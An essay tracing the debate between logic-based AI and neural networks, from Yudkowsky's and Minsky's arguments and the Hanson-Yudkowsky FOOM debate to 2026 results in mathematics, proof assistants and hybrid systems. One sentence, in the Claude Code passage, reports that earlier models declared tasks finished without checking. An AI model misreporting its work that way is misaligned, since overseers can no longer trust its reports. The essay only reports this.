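In *Selling Nonapples*, Yudkowsky turned to systems whose supporters describe them as not centralised, not serial and not planned. He imagined a wagon maker whose wagons keep catching fire, and who announces that he will build them from "nonwood". The wagon maker may be right that wood is the problem, but no shop sells nonwood, and he still has to choose a material. The argument runs as follows:

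1. An architecture is useful because it makes decisions for the programmer.
2. A word like "serial" or "synchronous" settles one of these decisions, and its negation only reopens it.
3. So a list of negations leaves the programmer with more to decide and no help in deciding it.
4. Such a list is therefore a protest against a design and not yet a design.

Suppose there are ten ways to time the parts of a program, ten ways to divide control among them and ten ways to store knowledge, and the standard design uses one of each. Rejecting all three standard choices still leaves 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 designs, and most of them may be terrible.

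The economist Robin Hanson said his own field had this problem "in spades". People who think standard economics has failed often propose replacing equilibrium with non-equilibrium, or selfish behaviour with non-selfish behaviour, without saying which of the many alternatives they mean.

One reader objected that programmers use "asynchronous" for a fairly specific method, whatever the word literally means. Another said the method wasn't mysterious, since a process looks for messages when convenient, as people check their mailboxes. The same reader added that Brooks must have had a real architecture because people had built robots with it. A third argued that evolution had produced intelligence by combining simple local systems, so engineers might do the same. Yudkowsky answered that evolution has far more time than engineers do. He also granted that Brooks had written real programs, and said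 that someone who merely advocates "non-equilibrium economics" deserves much stronger criticism.

The readers were right about Brooks, whose layers and overrides are specified precisely enough to build. The argument works better against slogans such as "bottom-up" and "emergent". It doesn't work against backpropagation, which is a precise recipe for changing each weight, or ant colony optimisation, which is a pair of formulas. Supporters of either method can answer the argument by stating the method, but they then need evidence that the method works, and the failure of logic-based AI provides little.

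### Systems that fit neither camp

Yudkowsky's best example of a system outside both camps is the Bayesian network. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table giving its probability for every state of the variables that point to it. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days and a sprinkler runs on 30 percent, independently of the rain. Either one always makes the lawn wet, and nothing else does. The lawn is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 percent of days. Someone who sees a wet lawn should raise the probability of rain from 20 percent to 0.2/0.44, or about 45 percent. If they then learn the sprinkler was on, the probability drops back to 20 percent. The new evidence has weakened an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic, and every step follows from the axioms of probability.

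Bayesian networks have most of the virtues that people claimed for connectionist systems. They are distributed, can work in parallel, can handle incomplete evidence, and can learn their probability tables from data. But a person can also write the tables by hand and prove that the answers are correct. For large networks, programs often use an approximate method that provably approaches the right answer if it runs for long enough, though in practice people stop it earlier. Yudkowsky called Bayesian networks a different kind of algorithm, not a blend of logic and neural networks.

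His other example was a legged robot he had seen at a neuroscience seminar. It learned to run in about a minute, though it was held steady along one axis. The robot was so quick that someone at an earlier showing reportedly accused the presenter of speeding up the video. It was controlled by a network of about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, which the builders had worked out from a detailed study of biology. This network was much closer to a real nervous system than a backpropagation network is, yet its builders knew exactly how it worked.

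These examples show that several choices people treat as one are separate. A system can be distributed and still provable, or neural and easy to understand. This is a problem for anyone who blames brittleness on logic and central design together, because a rival might need to change only one.

One reader who remembered the 1980s thought the division was more real than Yudkowsky allowed. For many people, this reader wrote, "neural networks" stood for continuous mathematics in general, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. AI researchers then didn't learn continuous mathematics and didn't want to see it in their papers. The reader agreed that neither camp was a single technique, since logicians had been exploring many kinds of logic since the 1970s, but thought the field had gone through a big cultural change.

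This reply has some force. Backpropagation is fairly simple calculus, and Yudkowsky was astonished that researchers took 17 years to get to it from the perceptron. Without hindsight, he would have guessed between five minutes and three days. A field that avoids calculus can easily miss such a method, so it was reasonable to expect other easy discoveries in the same neglected area. But that is a reason to try neglected approaches, and it would hold even if logic-based AI had been doing well.

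### When a rival's failure is evidence

Yudkowsky overstated his case when he wrote that the failure of a thousand systems written in Prolog, a logic programming language, was not "even suggestive evidence" that logic-based AI could not produce general intelligence.

Repeated failure by able people is usually some evidence against their method. A short calculation, using invented numbers, shows how much that failure should support a rival method.

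Suppose exactly one route leads to general intelligence, and the starting probabilities are 40 percent for logic, 20 percent for neural networks, 10 percent for swarms and 30 percent for something else. If logic is the right route, there is a 40 percent chance that researchers using it would still have failed so far. If it is the wrong route, they were certain to fail. After the failure, logic's share is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the others keep 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing each share by their total, 0.76, gives the new probabilities. The last column also accounts for the failure of neural networks up to 2008, assuming a 70 percent chance that they would have failed up to then even if they were the right route.

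| Route | At the start | After logic fails | After networks fail too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 40% | 21% | 23% |
| Neural networks | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Swarms | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Something else | 30% | 39% | 43% |

The failure of logic-based AI raises the probability of the neural-network route by only six percentage points, and the failure of neural networks themselves cancels that gain. Networks also remain exactly twice as likely as swarms when logic fails, so that failure is no reason to prefer one to the other. If logic and networks were the only two possibilities, at 50 percent each, the same failure would raise networks to 71 percent, so considering only these two makes weak evidence look strong.

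The size of the gain also depends on how likely logic-based AI was to fail even if it was the right approach. If that likelihood was 90 percent, its failure raises the probability that neural networks are the right approach only from 20 to 21 percent.

The gain can also vanish or reverse. If several routes could work and their chances are independent, logic's failure doesn't change networks' chances. If the routes share an obstacle, logic's failure lowers networks' chances too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the computers of the time were powerful enough for general intelligence, and that if they were, logic and networks each had an independent 40 percent chance of reaching it. Networks' initial chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. Logic's failure lowers the probability that the computers were powerful enough to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent, which reduces networks' chance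 to 0.375 × 0.4 = 15 percent.

A diagnosis of why logic-based AI failed is more useful than a count of its failures, because one can check whether a rival has the same fault. McDermott's complaint about deduction, for example, is specific enough to test this way.

### The brain as an example

Supporters of neural networks had a better argument that did not depend on the failure of logic-based AI. The human brain is an intelligent network of neurons, so at least one such network can be intelligent. Yudkowsky replied in *Failure By Analogy* (2008) by asking why anyone should compare their network to a human brain and not to an earthworm's. He thought a backpropagation network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Perhaps brains work well because they were improved by natural selection over a long time, and neurons were just the material available. People once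 built flying machines that flapped their wings like birds, but the machines failed to fly. The Wright brothers flew because they understood lift, and their calculations did not depend on the existence of birds.

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) accepted that one huge network could in principle learn everything by itself, since human brains came out of one great search. But he raised the question of how much time and resources this would take, because the search that produced human brains took about a billion years and an enormous number of lives.

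Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that analogies are a good source of guesses, as long as someone tests them. This seems right. The brain shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't show that backpropagation can find one or how much computing that would take. Logic-based AI had no such example, unless the brain itself runs a symbol system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn believed.

A later critic also found a better comparison than the Wright brothers. The Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon even though they wrongly thought smoke lifted it, rather than heat. People can succeed with a poor theory of a machine if they can build, test and improve it, and deep learning developed more like the Montgolfiers' balloon than the Wrights' aeroplane.

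### Minsky's case for combining the two

Minsky called the choice between symbols and networks "simply a wrong question". He criticized the symbolic camp for caring too much about consistency and proof, and the connectionists for wanting as little built-in structure as possible. He thought that logic could not use near misses or analogies, and that the rest of a system could not access the knowledge in a network's weights.

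He also thought that networks were bad at doing several things at once. To work on two unrelated tasks, a network has to divide in two. If each task then splits into two more, each subtask gets at most a quarter of the network, and this can continue until no part is large enough to do anything well. Solving hard problems also means exploring one option, then going back to the start and trying another while remembering what the first one showed. The networks of the time lacked the short-term memory for this.

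Minsky's solution was to use many representations together, with managers to choose between them. He suggested that when people hear "Mary gave Jack the book", they picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes, and make assumptions about Mary's and Jack's motives. If one way of thinking fails, they can switch to another.

Yudkowsky pitied people who tried hard to think beyond logic and neural networks and then proposed a hybrid of the two. He said that a compromise isn't always the best design, even if it sounds wise. He was right that combining two failed approaches does not in itself produce a successful one, since a hybrid could easily have the faults of both. But this objection is weaker against Minsky, who explained which jobs each part should do and why the other part would do them badly.

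Minsky's forecasts did less well. He expected uniform networks to start failing as problems grew larger, though he allowed that this might happen only at scales larger than people needed. That qualification makes the forecast hard to refute, but large language models, which mostly repeat a single design many times, went much further than his essay would suggest. He also predicted that designers would combine learning machines with huge stores of hand-programmed common sense, but only the learning machines became central to AI.

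### What Yudkowsky expected from neural networks

People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's 2008 essays amounted to a prediction that neural networks would fail. His defenders say he was attacking bad arguments for networks, and that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. He never wrote that networks could not work, and he admired the running robot. But he wrote "I'm no fan of neurons" in his reply to the comment signed by Minsky. In another essay that year, he listed running neural networks on powerful computers among the ways people convince themselves they can build AI without understanding how intelligence works.

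Yudkowsky (1998) was even clearer in an older message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, which called both paradigms "flat wrong" and said that thought had to be programmed by hand, with a lot of hard work. That forecast about how people would build AI was wrong, but his criticism of treating logic's failure as support for its rivals does not depend on it and remains sound.

Some defenders have suggested he might have privately expected more from neural networks and kept quiet because he thought they would be dangerous. A critic replied that he could have published a hash of his prediction, a code that hides a text but lets its writer prove later what it said. Without such a record, there is no reason to give anyone credit for a secret forecast.

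Yudkowsky has since conceded the main point. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he recalled saying that stacking more layers of transformers, the network design behind most language models, would not lead all the way to general intelligence. GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected, and he said "I guess I was incorrect". It is less clear when he changed his mind. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a post about the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, described Facebook exchanges with him from around 2016 to 2018. The commenter later checked the old comments and called these recollections unreliable.

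His mistake was common. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who made the same mistake, recalls that Yudkowsky seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. He also recalls that hardly anyone foresaw how far neural networks would go after about 2012.

### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky made more specific forecasts in a long debate with Hanson about whether one AI could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed everything else. They called this "FOOM", and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards. A 2023 review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, asks of each forecast which man's view would have left a believer less surprised by what happened. Its main verdicts are these:

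| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before computer emulations of scanned brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would improvements in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
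| What would matter most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Could a good design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |

Hanson admired the size and integration of Cyc's knowledge base, and expected serious AI projects to import it. He also predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models that could use ordinary writing came first. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in Cyc with a random string to test what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well after the same change, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or the wrong format for it.

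Yudkowsky was much less accurate about computing power. He estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. The review considers this a serious error, because deep learning advanced largely by running old methods on far more powerful hardware.

The question about human knowledge is harder to settle. Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned superhuman Go without studying any human games. But language models, which are much more general than a Go program, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

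The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, or about level if Cyc is given a lot of weight. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would fail, but this did not lead him to the method that succeeded. Hanson had the better idea of what would drive progress, despite being wrong about Cyc. Their record slightly supports Yudkowsky's own argument that seeing why one approach fails does not tell you which other approach will work.

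Yudkowsky, by contrast, says that reality turned out even further toward his side of the debate than he had argued, because systems like GPT-3 generalised widely with a very simple architecture. The reviewer searched the debate for an argument Yudkowsky remembered making, about people designing cars without a special brain area for it, but could not find it. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI could learn many different jobs, but had not clearly said that its design would be simple.

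Other readers disputed the verdicts too. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that the review read Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Another reader sided with Hanson on Cyc because they thought hand-built logic was still the only path to general intelligence and language models were impressive toys, a view that has become less plausible since 2023. A third thought that if people still seriously disagree about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

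## How neural networks have fared since 2012

Neural networks were out of fashion when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008. They became popular again through ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and failed if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that failed on 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which looked for visual features that people had designed.

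The winning network learned by backpropagation, which had been well known since 1986, but the scale was new. The network had 60 million weights, and its builders trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, which were made for video games but can also quickly do the arithmetic that training requires.

Language models apply the same method to text. During training, a network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If that part is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, backpropagation changes the weights to raise that probability. Over trillions of words, the network gets better at prediction partly by learning grammar, facts and some methods of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which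 a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, give an idea of how fast neural networks have improved. Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025 and reported a best score of about 9 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but tools probably account for only a small part of the gap.

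Progress in mathematics has been even more surprising. In May 2026 a model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specially for mathematics or set up to search for proofs. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an August post by the blogger Zvi, listed further results, including the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central question in group theory. A month later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, this was one of six remaining problems with a million-dollar prize.

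The models of 2026 write programs, answer legal questions and prove theorems, which NETtalk and the ant algorithms could not do. They are therefore much better evidence about general intelligence than anything either school had before.

### What people had forecast

Connectionists made some very bad forecasts. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

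Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a better forecast. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports a February 2026 podcast in which he revisited his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods would not matter much, and that computing power, data and the amount of training would matter more. This describes the following nine years fairly well. But the public knows the hypothesis mainly from his later accounts, and it gave no date by which a particular ability would arrive.

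Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compared two expectations in the early years of deep learning. In the engineer's view, a program that recognises dogs is one tool among many, and general intelligence would need a new architecture more like ordinary programming. In the biologist's view, the brain uses similar cells for seeing, thinking and wanting, so a network that matches the visual part of the brain may need only small changes to do what the other parts do. The biologist's view has held up better, as one network design, the transformer, now handles pictures, conversation and mathematics.

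Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat about Cyc, argued in a March 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall. Sublime's *The AI Race* (2024) argued that deep neural networks were a poor basis for general intelligence. In March 2024, Axios reported in *The road map to AI's next level could be nature* that the company Verses thought the methods behind ChatGPT would never reach general intelligence. Its chief executive, Gabriel René, saw no evidence that such models could act outside their training data. Verses proposed a web of small agents inspired by ecosystems, with models 99 percent smaller.

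The proofs of 2026 are a good answer to René, since nobody had written them down for a model to copy. Their ingredients were familiar, but most human mathematicians also work by combining known tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new in solving the Erdős problem and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". No web of small ecosystem-like agents has a comparable record.

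Some doubts about AI progress are too vague to check. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having found further progress implausible at every stage since 2019. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Both claims could be true of a system far more capable than people.

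### Whether resemblance to the brain explains the success

Supporters of neural networks had pointed to the brain as proof that such a system could work. If the networks succeeded because they resemble the brain, the features engineers borrowed from it should account for their performance, and closer copies should do better.

Engineers borrowed both the idea of units with weighted connections and the layered design of image networks from the brain. As a commenter on Slate Star Codex explained, light-sensitive cells in the eye pass signals to brain cells that detect edges, which pass signals to cells that detect more complex features. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had worked out much of this by the 1960s. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 likewise learned to detect edges in its first layer.

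Backpropagation sends an exact error backwards through every connection, using the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Connections between neurons in the brain mostly carry signals one way, and neuroscientists have not found a mechanism there that does the same calculation, though some have proposed mechanisms that would approximate it.

Attention, the main mechanism in transformers, comes from work on machine translation, though it shares its name with a concept in psychology. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big," the network interprets "it" by calculating a score for each of the other words. If "trophy" scores 3 and "case" scores 1, and we ignore the rest, the network turns these scores into shares of e³/(e³ + e¹) = 88 percent and 12 percent. It then adds information from the two words to its representation of "it" in those proportions.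 A network can do this for every word at once, which suits graphics processors well.

The same commenter thought general intelligence would surely need recurrent connections, which feed later activity back into earlier layers and are common in the brain. Transformers have no such loops within a single pass, yet they overtook the recurrent networks previously used for language. The commenter was partly right, because a language model's output is fed back in as input while it generates text, which is a different kind of loop.

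The brain is also large, with about 86 billion neurons, but it learns language from far fewer words than a language model does. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. A language model trained on a trillion words gets 10,000 times as many, and the largest models get more.

Closer imitations of the brain have done worse. Spiking networks copy the way neurons send brief pulses. Each unit adds up its input, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1, the input is 0.6 at every step, and half the previous total leaks away each time, the totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the unit fires at the third step. Silent units use very little energy on specialized chips. But the sudden pulse causes the same problem for training as the perceptron's threshold did, and the usual solution is to treat the pulse as a smooth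 curve during backpropagation. SpikeGPT, a spiking language model from 2023, had 216 million weights, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built a much larger one, SpikingBrain, in 2025, but it started from the weights of an ordinary language model.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, founded Numenta in 2005 to build software based on his theory of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In the later version of the theory, the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns that each learn a model of objects and then vote on what they are sensing. Numenta's best-known software looked for anomalies in streams of data such as server readings, and its strongest results came on a benchmark the company had designed. By 2023 Numenta was selling a way to run ordinary language models faster.

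The Human Brain Project was the most ambitious attempt to simulate a human brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain could be built within ten years, and the European Union spent about €600 million on the project between 2013 and 2023. Many neuroscientists protested in 2014 that the simulation was premature, and the project gave it up as the main goal. The project produced detailed brain atlases, computing tools and new chips, but no simulated human brain. This failure provides little evidence about neural networks as an engineering method, since copying a brain in detail requires knowing the details.

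Resemblance to the brain was a useful source of ideas, but it does not explain the success of neural networks very well. The designs that succeeded were the ones people could train on huge amounts of data with the chips they had.

### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton offered this kind of explanation in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computing power, namely search and learning, work better in the long run. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, it buys about a thousand times as much after twenty, and a list of handwritten rules gains very little from that increase.

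The essay argues for computation over human knowledge, not against logic, though people often cite it in favour of ever larger neural networks. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue relied on massive search to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sublime describes Deep Blue as an expert system that used rules and logic to evaluate 200 million positions per second. Its victory can therefore count as a win for symbols as well as for computation. The lesson counts much more heavily against Cyc, which relied on handwritten knowledge.

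*Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific American, November 2025) reports that critics of Sutton's essay point to Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. This objection is weak because Sutton endorsed search. Jiayuan Mao's robotics research provides a better one. She used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the combination needed a tenth as many. With only 7,000 examples, the combination reached 92 percent. Needing fewer examples matters because examples of robots handling objects are expensive, though questions about a few shapes and colours are unusually easy to write as symbols.

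Sutton told Nature that his lesson still applied and that adding a symbolic, more handcrafted element was "probably a mistake". As a forecast, however, the lesson is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that any handcrafted system now ahead will lose in the long run. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling had little patience for the dispute and said she would use whatever made her robots better.

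### What logic achieved on its own

Logic-based programs had important successes without neural networks. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski, a leading logician, worked on the problem without solving it. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved that the equations were enough, after about eight days of systematically substituting equals for equals.

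Satisfiability solvers have been more useful. They look for a way to make every clause in a list true, where each clause is a set of alternatives such as "a is false or b is true". If the list also contains "a is false or b is false", guessing that a is true would require b to be both true and false. The solver then adds a new clause, "a is false", so that it never makes that guess again. Modern solvers repeat this millions of times. Engineers use them to check hardware and software, which is why the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, calls satisfiability "an engine for verification".

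In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to study triples of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². They showed that you can colour each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

Like chess, these problems have complete rules. For checking whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, logic has no serious competitor.

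### How a network and a proof assistant work together

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof by fixed logical rules. For the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, Lean starts with the assumptions that m and n are even and the goal that m + n is even. Since m and n are even, there are numbers a and b such that m = a + a and n = b + b. The goal is now to find a number r such that m + n = r + r.

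This step requires a guess for r. If a network proposes r = ab, the goal in Lean becomes a + a + b + b = ab + ab. This is false for a = 1 and b = 3, which give 8 on the left and 6 on the right, so no valid steps can finish the proof. If the network proposes r = a + b, the two sides match, and a routine for simple algebra completes the proof. The network does not have to be reliable, because Lean accepts only valid steps.

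Google DeepMind's AlphaProof turns this into a way of learning, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe in Nature. Its main loop has four steps:

1. The network receives the current goal, suggests several next steps, and estimates how promising the position is.
2. Lean tries each suggestion and returns either an error or the goals that remain.
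3. A search program spends more effort on the promising branches until no goals remain or time runs out.
4. If Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest those steps in similar positions.

The network's suggestions greatly reduce the search. If a proof needs eight steps and each has ten plausible choices, there are 100 million sequences to try, but only 256 if the right choice is always among the network's top two.

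This method needs a great many problems to practise on, and few existed in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which produced a training set of about 80 million formal problems. A bad translation did little harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. For a very hard problem, the system also generates many variants, trains on those, and returns to the original.

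In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The score would have earned a silver medal, but people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, while the students had only hours. Such systems improved quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean-based systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

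Lean's check eliminates hallucinated steps from a proof, but it doesn't ensure that the formal theorem means what was intended. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* therefore goes too far in saying that the check completely eliminates hallucinations. For example, if a formal statement treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean, so a careless author can prove something other than what they intended. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), whose proof came largely from language models, warns that people still have to check that the formal definitions match the intended ones.

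### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 neural networks settled a question in logic about 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with at most three alternatives in each clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and the best earlier methods needed about 1.31ⁿ steps in the worst case. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, some exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed number ε above zero, no method can always finish within 2^(εn) steps.

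On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any fixed ε as n grows, but it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that Anthropic's approach cannot beat existing methods on problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the approach will not replace practical solvers. Brunner and colleagues also showed that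 many results that had relied on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older hypothesis from 1990.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on October 16 and that a Lean version passed verification the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, but one still strong enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Going by these dates, Lean confirmed a proof the network had already found, whereas AlphaProof uses Lean at every step.

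The check does not supply everything people want from a proof. Impagliazzo told AFP in an interview that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

### Whether today's systems are hybrids

Marcus thinks the success of recent systems supports his view, which he has argued for more than 20 years, that neural networks need to work with symbols. He told the Korean newspaper 아시아경제 in January 2026 that deep learning alone would not reach general intelligence. In an interview that Infobae reported in November, he said that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programs since late 2023, and that everyone now did this but nobody wanted to admit it.

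He has some evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The more than 500,000 lines made up the program around the model, which carries out the model's requests and controls what information it receives. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems, recalls that models running without them used to declare tasks finished without checking and forget the middle of long jobs.

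The reply is that a model that calls a logical tool is not itself built from logic, just as using a calculator does not make a person's brain a calculator. Counting lines of code is a poor way to locate the intelligence, because the count leaves out the model's weights, which hold its knowledge. Infobae similarly notes that an expert system's rules contained the specialist's knowledge, whereas the program around a model today manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. Marcus also describes symbolic AI as really computer programming. By that definition every AI system is at least partly symbolic, so the claim that hybrids have won becomes nearly impossible to refute.

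A narrower claim, that general intelligence needs explicit inference for part of its reasoning, is easier to test. AlphaProof fits this claim, but later results count against it, even in mathematics, where explicit inference should help most. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. The model that solved the Erdős problem also had no proof-search system around it.

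Some recent experiments favour hybrids. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes one from Tufts University in February 2026 that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of blocks between three places, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A robot that combined a neural network for vision with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the best purely neural controller. The hybrid also solved a four-block version that none of the systems had seen 78 percent of the time, while the neural controllers never completed it. The hybrid used far less energy as well.

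Part of this gap may come from small errors adding up over more moves. The puzzle takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a robot that completes 7 moves 34 percent of the time would complete 15 moves about 10 percent of the time, and the hybrid's figure would fall from 95 to about 90 percent. Both did worse than this, so the extra block caused some additional trouble. The puzzle also has fixed, complete rules, which is ideal for a planner, and the neural controllers were robot models, not the strongest language models of 2026.

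Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested a symbolic program with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. It solved 13.33 percent of the public tasks at a cost of only $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. However, the contest limits computing power, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a larger network, had already passed 50 percent on another set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks in December 2025.

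Researchers' opinions are less one-sided than these results. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, according to Scientific American. The magazine also reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Two months later, Marcus wrote in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun had joined a company that "sounds like" a neurosymbolic one. Marcus was interpreting a company announcement, so this is weak evidence that LeCun changed his mind.

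### Whether brittleness went away

Neural networks also fail in ways that look a lot like brittleness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in 2014 that a tiny change to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, made a network 99.3 percent confident that it was a gibbon. To see how this can happen, suppose a simple unit has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel, all with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and a threshold of 1. A photograph gives a total of 0. If someone makes each pixel with a positive weight 0.02 brighter and each pixel with a negative weight 0.02 darker, every small change raises the total. Together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, and the unit turns on.

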